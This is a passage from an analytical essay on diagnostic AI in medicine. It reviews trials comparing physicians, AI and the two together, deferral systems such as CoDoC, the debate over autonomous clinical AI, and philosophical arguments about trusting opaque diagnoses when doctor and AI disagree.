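The scores of physicians with and without GPT-4 did not differ significantly. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. The interval is wide partly because GPT-4's score comes from three runs through the same six cases.

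Most of the physicians probably never saw AI answers as good as those that scored 92%, so the drop to 76% does not necessarily mean that they made the AI's answers worse. They had a chatbot that responded to whatever they typed, and more than half of them used such tools less than once a month or had never used them. The researchers refined their own prompt in advance and submitted it with the full text of each case. Goh and colleagues suggest that this difference in prompting may explain the result. The marking scheme may also have contributed because, like the one in Qazi's trial, it rewarded written reasoning, so a physician short of time could know the answer and still write too little. The trial is good evidence that giving doctors a chatbot does not give them the benefit of what it can do. It does not measure *c* or *w*, because nobody asked the physicians to review a finished AI diagnosis.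 In the later Stanford and Microsoft trial, physicians did get the AI's opinion on each case and scored higher, though the two trials' scores are not directly comparable.

A much broader review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

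| Comparison | Pooled effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the human | −0.54 |

People with AI did better than people without it, which is consistent with Friedman's theorem. The stronger version, that people with AI also do better than AI alone, did not hold on average, and it failed specifically where AI alone did better than people alone.

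Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people managed only 55%. Together they reached 69%, so people overturned more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

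Few of these experiments took place in a clinic, and nearly all predate today's LLMs. Some participants were doctors, while others were students or online pieceworkers. Results also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital. The pattern is still hard to dismiss, because it follows from the arithmetic if *w* and *c* do not improve as fast as the AI does.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) studied why radiologists don't gain more from AI. They had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so, even though the AI performed well by itself.

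Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the information correctly, and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own impression, so they did not revise their assessments enough when the AI was right and they were wrong. They also treated the prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same image. This counts the same evidence twice, as with a sepsis alert that reflects doctors' own suspicions, and makes radiologists too confident when the AI agrees with them. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can unlearn these habits, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both.

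### Evidence from real patients

Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) studied 461 virtual urgent-care visits in which real patients first answered an AI's questions in an online chat. The AI, from K Health, then proposed a diagnosis and treatment. A physician who could see the proposal spoke to the patient and made the final decision. Expert reviewers later rated 77% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67% of the physicians'.

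This study is closer to a test of checking than Goh's trial, because the physicians had a finished recommendation to accept or change, but it has serious weaknesses. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the visits were for simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, and that the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. The software's confidence was also too low to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, so the comparison leaves out those patients, who may be the ones who most needed a doctor. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have always read them, so some of their worse decisions may have come from ignoring the AI rather than from weighing its advice badly.

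A larger sample does not necessarily make it easier to tell whether clinicians improve on the AI's diagnoses. The 2026 review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* covers a study of 102,059 virtual primary-care visits in which clinicians chose the AI's top diagnosis 60.9% of the time. The other 39.1% includes corrections, mistakes and cases where both answers were defensible, and nobody can tell these apart without an independent record of what was wrong with each patient.

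The best-known hospital comparison, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024 preprint), covers 79 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians each read the patients' records as they stood at three moments and listed likely diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists and could seldom tell which came from o1. The table gives the share of cases in which the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

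| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The final version appeared in *Science* in April 2026 with 76 cases. At triage, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, the model scored 67.1% and the physicians scored between 50.0% and 55.3%. The records were as untidy as those in practice, which answers an old complaint that AI does well only on tidied cases.

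The two physicians worked from the same text as the model and never met the patients, so the study compares second opinions rather than doctors at work. It is evidence that *a* is high relative to what a physician can do with the same notes. It had no group of physicians using o1, so it doesn't measure *c* or *w*. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is, where to send the patient and what to do immediately, and that the exact diagnosis may matter less than these decisions.

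The preprint also reports that o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored a median of 86% on five written cases about managing patients, while physicians with GPT-4 scored 41%. This gap isn't evidence that physicians made the AI's answers worse, because they had no access to o1-preview, a newer model than GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 roughly matched GPT-4 alone, which scored 42%, and did somewhat better than physicians without it, who scored 34%.

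Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, sees it as support for a second set of eyes. He told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models are good at using information a physician has gathered, or at collecting it verbally from a patient, but not at the rest of the investigation. A doctor also examines the patient, notices hesitation in a voice, reads the old records and calls other people. Rodman's group now wants to use such models to check clinicians, by detecting when a doctor may be heading in the wrong direction.

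### Sending only some cases to a clinician

Software can settle the cases it handles well and pass the rest to a clinician, who then reviews some cases rather than all or none. The simplest way to do this is to have the AI report a result only when its estimated probability of being right is above a set threshold. K Health's software did something like this when it withheld a recommendation.

A threshold on the AI's confidence doesn't account for whether the clinician would do any better. If a scan is too blurred for anyone to read, passing it on wastes the radiologist's time. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) therefore proposed training a system on both the correct answers and the decisions of the people it works with, which they called learning to defer. The system uses past cases to estimate how likely the AI and the clinician each are to be right about a new patient,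 and hands over the case when the clinician is more likely to be right.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cases are clear and 200 are unclear, and that the AI and the clinician have different strengths:

| Who decides | Clear cases right | Unclear cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 776 (97%) | 124 (62%) | 900 |
| Clinician alone | 680 (85%) | 150 (75%) | 830 |
| AI for clear cases, clinician for unclear ones | 776 | 150 | 926 |

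Together, the AI and the clinician are more accurate than either alone, even though the clinician is less accurate than the AI overall and sees only a fifth of the patients. This works because the clinician never has to decide whether to overrule the AI. The clinician doesn't see the clear cases, so *c* is zero there, and the AI's weak answers to the unclear ones are never used.

Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, used existing records to test a system called CoDoC. It learns the range of a diagnostic AI's confidence scores in which clinicians have done better, and defers to clinicians in those cases. On British breast-screening data, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload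 by 66%. But the radiologists had read these cases without software selecting them, and they may read differently when they get only the difficult images. The estimates of whether the AI or clinicians do better can also go out of date when a hospital's scanner, patients or staff change.

The 24 errors among the clear cases in the example also reach patients without a clinician's review, because the system does not pass on a case when its confidence is high, even if its diagnosis is wrong. Whether this is acceptable again depends on how the errors are weighed. A hospital might reasonably keep a human reader for any disease that is quickly fatal, however high the software's confidence.

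Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled split a task in advance into parts for the human and the AI. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with so few results it could easily be chance.

### The argument for AI alone

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* that medicine should prepare to remove the clinician from some tasks. They open the essay, available online as Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by rejecting the view of Robert Wachter, a physician who had written in a book on AI in healthcare that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care and AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

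Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former White House adviser, and Baker-Butler is a research fellow at the university. The other two authors stand to gain if they are right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. In a later article, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla discloses an investment in a primary-care start-up, co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants. Such a company could cut costs if it no longer needed that supervision. These interests are a reason to check the evidence carefully, though much of it comes from researchers with no connection to either man.

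Their argument has two steps. The first is that LLMs already match or beat physicians at taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the main studies:

- In 159 simulated consultations, physicians judged Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a research system that interviews patients, better than physicians at drawing out the patient's complaint (97% favourable ratings against 50%) and at taking a medical history (85% against 50%).
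- OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset.
- Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, tested on 56 difficult cases, reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, and at 19.1% lower cost per case. The physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

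The second step in their argument is that adding a human makes the results worse once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone. They base this on the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, Goh's trial, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. They attribute the loss partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This aversion appears in about three-quarters of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians lose skill by relying on it, and they predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

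Algorithm aversion and automation bias both make a clinician's review worse, and the same doctor can show both in a single morning. Aversion raises *c* because doctors reject correct AI answers, and automation bias lowers *w* because they accept wrong ones.

Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes Emanuel's argument, in which the AI is right 99.9% of the time and doctors who correct it "can also introduce errors". At that accuracy the argument is almost impossible to rebut, because even a clinician who caught all the AI's mistakes would make the diagnoses less accurate overall by overturning more than about one in a thousand of its correct answers.

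However, none of the diagnostic results above is close to 99.9%. For an AI that is right 60% of the time, like o3 on its complex cases, *a*/(1 − *a*) is only 1.5. A clinician who overturned 8.9% of its right answers would need to correct just over 13% of its wrong ones to break even. Doctors who solve 16% of such cases alone might not manage that, because the cases the AI gets wrong are probably also harder for them. But a doctor who could read the AI's reasoning, use a library and ask a colleague might. Showing that the AI outperforms doctors does not establish that their review does harm, and the essay relies on far fewer studies for the claim of harm.

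The authors partly concede this by making an exception for radiology, where they think humans and AI together still do best because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). This exception is hard to reconcile with Agarwal's finding that radiologists gain little from seeing the AI's prediction. The authors also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that in a few recent studies physicians still matched or outperformed AI, for instance on cases with unusual features.

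They reasonably set aside an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies had tested older versions of ChatGPT and newer models are much better. But GPT-4, o1-preview and o3 now have successors too. Newer models strengthen the case that AI is more accurate than doctors, but they also make the existing evidence about how doctors change its answers less applicable, since that evidence comes from older models. Doctors may find it harder to catch a better model's mistakes, or easier to work with a model that clearly indicates when its answers are uncertain.

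### What the critics dispute

Wachter replied in an essay, "On Straw Men and Doormen", and then published a response from Emanuel and Baker-Butler. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) shows that the two sides agree on a good deal. Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform humans when it receives "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes hinder it. He doubts that patients can supply those facts themselves, because they usually don't know which details matter.

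His evidence was a randomised study from Oxford. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to work out what was wrong and how urgently to seek care. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so in about a third of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home.

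Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the Oxford study bad because its participants were acting out someone else's illness. They argue that a person having the worst headache of their life would not just type "bad headache", as someone reading about it might. This is a fair criticism of that example, but it proves less than they suggest, because AMIE's good results also came from trained actors presenting someone else's case. However, AMIE ran the interview and asked follow-up questions, while the Oxford participants had to decide what to tell a general-purpose chatbot. Together, the two results suggest that an AI needs to take the history actively, and that its accuracy on written cases does not predict how well it will do when a layperson summarises the problem.

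They answer Wachter's general point with Zeltzer's study, in which the AI gathered its facts directly from real patients and still did better than the physicians. This is their best evidence, but it shows only that an AI can manage without a doctor's summary for a urinary infection or a cough, not that it can do so for a confused 80-year-old with five illnesses.

A related doubt concerns the start of a case, when a doctor has little information and must keep several possibilities in mind. In *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023) found that an early version of ChatGPT did worst at this stage. Over 36 written cases, it scored 60% on the initial differential and 77% on the final diagnosis. In the Boston results, o1 also did worst at triage, but the physicians' performance dropped more, so o1's lead was largest when the least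 was known. A model's weakness early on is a reason to wait for more tests, but it supports a doctor's review only if the doctor does better at that stage.

The doormen in Wachter's title come from a familiar story about automation, in which a hotel replaces its doorman with an automatic door and then discovers that he also greeted guests, called taxis and kept an eye on who came in. Wachter thinks that physicians likewise do many things besides diagnosing and choosing treatment, and that patients will go on valuing them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that nobody dies because a hotel keeps its doorman, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. That figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how many of those errors an unsupervised AI, or a doctor using AI, would avoid.

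The physician Vinay Prasad, who finds the *JAMA* argument plausible, has a sharper reply to the doorman argument. He agrees that patients will always need consolation, but says that an oncologist may spend only a small part of the week giving it, and that an oncology nurse or a general doctor could do it as well. If so, the human part of care justifies keeping humans near the patient but not letting them alter the diagnosis.

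John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, also wants to widen the question. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Owens (2026) reports that Whyte asked whether performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine, and whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. The first point is sound, but it concerns what else doctors do and doesn't address the accuracy claim. The second is about preference, and a patient's answer might change if they learned which option was less likely to miss a heart attack.

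The strongest objection is that better scores in these studies may not mean healthier patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician draws on decades of attempts to improve hospital care by measuring it. Hospitals often got better at a measured step, such as following a guideline, without their patients getting healthier. Ranji sees the same risk in scores for history-taking, test selection and diagnosis. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, an LLM-based support system improved clinicians' written diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed.

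The Kenyan trial compared clinicians with and without AI, so Emanuel could answer that the clinicians were the obstacle, but he would then have to explain why the plans they wrote improved. More likely, many primary care patients recover, or don't, regardless of how precisely they were diagnosed. If so, a ten-point advantage in diagnostic accuracy may help patients less than it sounds, whether it comes from AI alone or from a doctor's review. The cardiologist Eric Topol made a similar complaint about the *JAMA* essay, and Southwick quotes his conclusion that AI's superiority in real-world medicine "remains unproven".

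Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who both co-authored Goh's trial and so know the evidence that AI can do better alone, make a different argument. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes their article in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which argues that a doctor should remain accountable for treatment even where AI is better at diagnosis, because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the result. A doctor could do all of that without changing the AI's diagnosis.

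Emanuel agrees that AI needs testing on real patients and says that the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment is holding back the trials. A trial that sends some patients home without a doctor's review does need such rules, but a hospital can measure the effect of a review without them. It can record the AI's answer before the clinician opens the case, record the clinician's decision, and compare both with the diagnosis that later tests confirm. This would give it *a*, *c* and *w* for its own staff and patients, disease by disease, while every patient still saw a doctor. As with the lung-clot scans, however, few patients may have the later test, and those who do are often the ones whose first diagnosis somebody doubted.

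## Whether a doctor may accept a diagnosis no one can explain

A hospital that measured *a*, *c* and *w* might find that its patients did best when clinicians did not change the AI's diagnoses. Its doctors could still object that they would be telling people they had a disease when nobody, including the software's developers, could explain the diagnosis. Some philosophers think a good enough record of accuracy answers this objection. Others think doctors need reasons, or owe them to their patients, however good the record is.

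### The comparison with aspirin

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London used such cases in 2019 to defend opaque AI. His argument is roughly this:

1. Doctors may rely on a treatment that careful tests have shown to work, even if nobody can explain how.
2. Careful tests can also show that an opaque AI diagnoses accurately.
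3. So doctors may rely on an opaque AI for the tasks those tests covered.

London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this belief was false. He also notes that experienced doctors often cannot say how they reached a judgment. A hospital that chooses a simple model over a more accurate one will leave some patients undiagnosed, and London calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice".

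Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers have reason to consider this. An accurate system does no good if doctors refuse to use it, but that point is about adoption, and London could answer that the doctors should change their minds.

The comparison with drugs is easier to challenge. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* (2021), argue that a doctor who prescribes a poorly understood drug can at least tell the patient who took part in the trials and what they measured. An AI, they argue, might base its answer on a combination of factors that makes no sense to anyone, including, in their invented example, education, coffee drinking, hair colour and holidays in Italy. This only partly answers London,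 because a good study of an AI also records who took part and how often the AI was right, and a doctor can tell the patient that.

A more important difference is that a doctor who prescribes aspirin may not know how it relieves pain but does know why this patient needs it, while a doctor who accepts an opaque diagnosis cannot explain the reason for treating the patient at all. A mistaken diagnosis is also harder to notice than a failed treatment. A patient whose headache persists can tell that the aspirin has failed, but a patient who takes blood thinners for a clot that never existed may feel well and credit the treatment.

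Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, whereas an AI's accuracy can decay. They imagine an AI that has correctly learned that cancers are more serious in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the AI still overestimates the danger for people nearby, and some of them have unnecessary surgery. They think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. The example supports repeated testing, which London also wants, but explanation would help too, because someone who knew that the AI relied on postcodes would have a reason to retest it when the factory closed.

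Accuracy tests also need a correct answer to compare the AI's answer with. For bone marrow cells, that answer is a label from human experts, and Gitau argues that two experts can disagree about a borderline cell without either being simply wrong. If developers settle such cases by majority vote, the disagreement disappears from the data. An accuracy of 94% means the AI matched the experts' convention 94% of the time. London's argument is therefore stronger for an infection that a laboratory culture later confirms than for a category that specialists define by agreement.

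### Trusting the process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a general account of why a good record can justify belief. They call it computational reliabilism:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time.
2. People can establish that an AI is such a process without following its calculation.
3. So a doctor can be justified in believing what an opaque AI reports.

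Durán and Jongsma describe four kinds of evidence that an AI is reliable. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, and test whether a result reflects something real or is a quirk of the model. They can also look at where similar systems have succeeded and failed, and ask experts to judge the system. Reliability also depends on the hospital. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

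Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can give a doctor reason to trust an opaque program. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against relying on explanations added to an opaque model, but a weaker one against using models simple enough to follow directly. Their article is also not entirely consistent. As Véliz and colleagues note, one passage calls transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, although the rest argues that doctors can do without it.

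A doctor who is justified in believing an AI's diagnosis must still decide how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma imagine an AI that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Doctors who believe the AI and want to be safe could still treat the baby differently. Some would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection.

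Reliabilism also leaves open how a doctor should apply the AI's overall record to a particular patient. If an AI is right about 90% of patients, a doctor who knows nothing else can be 90% confident in its answer. But the doctor usually knows something else about the patient, and has to decide whether it should change that confidence.

### Authorities and advisers

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority if its belief should replace one's own. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) uses Arnon Keren's definition, on which an authority's word is also a reason for "disregarding other relevant evidence". An expert adviser's opinion, by contrast, is one more piece of evidence to weigh. If a doctor thinks a scan is clear and an AI reports a clot, the doctor should weigh both readings if the AI is an adviser, but drop their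 own if it is an authority.

A doctor can sensibly drop their own reading of an image when an AI has the same image and reads it better. Bjerring and Busch accept this reasoning and conclude that, other things being equal, doctors will be obliged to follow AI that is more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than they are. However, they assume a future AI with more information than even an expert has. The obligation is much less clear when the doctor has examined the patient and the AI has only a scan.

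Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), reject the obligation because they think AI cannot be an expert, since it lacks the necessary understanding and intellectual abilities. But they argue that a person who has learned to use an AI well can form a "hybrid" with it that is both an expert and an authority. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, they apply this account to LLMs too and say AI can have at most weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

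Authority probably does not require understanding. A thermometer understands nothing, yet a nurse rightly trusts its reading over the feel of a patient's forehead. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that people who compare AI to human experts need not claim that AI is an expert, only that it can be a source of authority and trust. They think AI may be both an instrument and an expert. The philosopher Rico Hauswald has also defended the idea of artificial epistemic authorities.

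The words used to describe AI can affect practice. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on melanoma, warns that once clinicians think of AI as an "expert guide", they will find it hard to justify ignoring its advice. A sensible compromise is to treat the AI as an authority only on the question it has answered. A very accurate AI might replace the doctor's reading of a scan, but the doctor would still judge what the scan means for a frail patient who fears surgery. Pozzi and colleagues think AI outputs can stand alone only in exceptional cases, such as checking retinal images for diabetic eye disease.

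### When the doctor and the AI disagree

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens raised a problem in 2020 that a good average record does not solve. They imagine a dermatologist who is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease, while an AI is about equally confident that it is another. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. To resolve a disagreement with an equally competent source, a doctor needs its reasons or a meaningful measure of its confidence.
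2. An opaque AI gives no reasons, and its stated confidence is often too high.
3. So the doctor can only stick to the first diagnosis or defer, without good grounds for either.

How much weight the doctor should give the AI's confidence depends partly on how accurate that confidence is. Suppose the two diseases were equally likely to begin with, the doctor and the AI each favor a different one with 80% confidence, and they make their mistakes independently. If both are right 80% of the time at that confidence, the two diagnoses remain equally likely. If the AI is right only 60% of the time at that confidence, the doctor's diagnosis has about a 73% chance of being correct. Developers can measure such overconfidence on past cases without opening the model, and Grote and Berens accept that with accurate confidence scores the best decision would be clear. So this part of their argument depends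 more on the AI being badly calibrated than on it being opaque. The AI's reasons would still help the dermatologist find out whether it had missed something, such as a cream the patient had been using.

Colleagues cannot always explain their diagnoses either. A radiologist, for example, may recognise a tumour at a glance without being able to say how. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* accepts this but argues that a colleague differs from a deployed model partly because doctors can question colleagues and hold them to account. LLMs have since weakened the first difference, because doctors can question them at length, but doctors still cannot hold them to account.

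*The Deception of Certainty* compares the doctor to a novice choosing between two experts, but questions how often such deadlocks happen. The British heart-scan trial showed that disagreement is fairly common, though further tests could probably settle many cases.

Pozzi and colleagues use one patient to compare a doctor's options. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. An imaginary but well-tested AI called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely. Untreated lung clots kill up to 30% of patients, but small ones may not need treatment, and blood thinners can cause serious bleeding.

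If Dr Parker defers to PE-TER, she prescribes the full dose. The decision is quick and draws on the outcomes of many similar patients. But the patient has told her about a bad experience with blood thinners, and PE-TER has no access to that conversation. Each has information the other lacks, so an argument for following the better-informed source doesn't clearly favour PE-TER. Grote and Berens thought that deferring could still seem reasonable, especially for a novice, because an AI has usually learned from several experts. They also worried that doctors would defer to protect themselves from blame.

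**Overruling.** Dr Parker follows her own plan. The World Health Organization and others say in their guidelines that clinicians must be able to overrule an AI, but Pozzi and colleagues object that such guidelines don't specify when clinicians should. She may be ignoring a useful warning, and a habit of overruling can make diagnoses less accurate overall. Pozzi and colleagues found few documented cases of patients harmed in this way, so they cite a 2015 accident at Alton Towers, a theme park in England, where five people were seriously injured on a rollercoaster after staff overrode its computerised safety system.

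**Seeking a second human opinion.** Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor must consult another doctor whenever the AI contradicts the first doctor's initial diagnosis. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which Kempt and Nagel think a doctor and an AI cannot do. They compare the AI to a colleague who gives a different diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it. They say the first doctor should not simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record. This is convincing about responsibility but less so about which diagnosis is right, because the dead colleague's excellent record is still evidence for theirs.

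Dr Parker's patient may not have time for a second opinion. The second doctor might also suggest a clot-dissolving drug, which would leave three plans instead of two. Kempt and Nagel designed their rule for diagnoses, and it works better for a question with one right answer, such as whether there is a clot.

Their rule also does nothing when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. Suppose each is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients on a yes-or-no diagnosis. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 180 patients and both be wrong about 10. If half of their mistakes coincide, perhaps because both rely on the same blurred scan, they will disagree about only 100 and both be wrong about 50. The rule then sends fewer patients to a second doctor and misses five times as many errors. Pozzi and colleagues call this kind of agreement "false confirmation", a term they take from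 other researchers, and it can also make the doctor more confident in the mistake.

Pozzi and colleagues think Dr Parker should first find the source of the disagreement. She and PE-TER may have used different evidence, weighed the same evidence differently, or given priority to different risks. She could then repeat a test, or compromise on a shorter course of blood thinners. Doctors work more like this than by a fixed rule, and the British cardiologists said they would usually order more tests. But a compromise isn't necessarily safer, since a short course could cause a bleed and still fail to prevent another clot. Pozzi and colleagues also reject any standard protocol, so their approach gives a tired doctor little more guidance than the override rules they criticise.

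### What the patient needs to know

Patients have their own reasons for wanting an explanation. Bjerring and Busch argue as follows:

1. Doctors should follow an AI that is better than they are.
2. Doctors should also help patients make informed decisions, which requires explaining the reasons for a diagnosis or recommendation.
3. Nobody can explain the reasons behind an opaque AI's output.
4. So a doctor who follows such an AI will sometimes fail to give patients what they need to decide.

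In one example, an AI estimates that a woman called Mary has a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. She asks why her risk is so high, and her doctor can cite only the AI's track record. The AI then ranks removing both breasts well above hormone treatment, the option Mary would prefer, and the doctor cannot explain the ranking to her.

Mary's question about hormone treatment matters more to her decision than her question about why she has cancer. Doctors often cannot tell a patient why she in particular has cancer, and she can still make an informed choice without knowing. But knowing why hormone treatment ranks low could change Mary's choice. If it ranks low because many women stop taking the tablets, she might decide that she would keep taking them, but that won't help if the reason is that her type of tumour resists the drug.

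Durán and Jongsma think the real threat to a patient's autonomy is a lack of options. They propose that the AI rank several treatments and that the doctor or the AI add the risks and side effects, so that doctor and patient can discuss each one. That would help Mary a lot, but the ranking can contain a hidden value judgment. Véliz and colleagues point out that an opaque recommendation may rest on assumptions about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth. If the AI ranks treatments by length of life alone, Mary needs to know that, even if nobody can explain the rest of its calculation.

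The bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have argued that patients have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment. They later proposed that patients should also be able to contest an AI's diagnosis, and that to do so they need information about the data the AI used, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work was divided between the AI and the staff. Dr Parker's patient could ask whether PE-TER's data included the earlier bleeding, how many of the patients it learned from had kidney disease, how often it is wrong about small clots, and whether Dr Parker formed her own view before seeing its advice. Doctors need the same answers to challenge PE-TER's advice themselves.

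People can answer these questions without following the model's calculation, so an opaque AI can be contestable. The answers show where the AI is likely to be wrong, but they may not show whether it is wrong in a particular case. They are also of little use to a patient who has nobody to raise them with. A review of the wider debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black-box AI that acts autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

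### If the AI were never wrong

London's defence and computational reliabilism both depend on accuracy, so a perfect diagnostic record would make them very hard to reject. It would also remove the problem that Grote and Berens describe, because a dermatologist who knew that the AI was never wrong would know how to resolve every disagreement about a diagnosis. The dermatologist would not have to worry about false confirmation or the AI's accuracy declining over time, and would not need a second doctor to settle what disease the patient had.

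Bjerring and Busch's argument would still hold if the AI were better than the doctor, because they assume that it is. It would matter less for a simple diagnosis, since a patient with a broken wrist loses little by not knowing how the software found the fracture. It would still matter for Mary, whose choice depends on the reasons behind a ranking. The premature baby's doctors would also still disagree, because even if the AI correctly put the risk of sepsis at 30%, they would have to decide whether that was high enough to justify antibiotics.

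People would also remain responsible for treatment, as Parsons and Rodman argued. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* argues that holding clinicians responsible becomes ethically strained when they cannot realistically question an AI's output. A perfect diagnostic record would ease that strain for the diagnosis, but not for the treatment.

For some diagnoses, "never wrong" has no clear meaning. Haematologists would have to agree on which borderline cells count as plasma cells before anyone could call an AI perfect at identifying them.

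## Models whose reasoning a clinician can follow

A clinician who doubts an interpretable model's result can trace how the inputs produced it. This resolves much of the dispute about unexplained diagnoses, as long as the model is accurate and the explanation matches the model's calculation. Different types of interpretable model give clinicians different things to check and correct.

### Points-based risk scores

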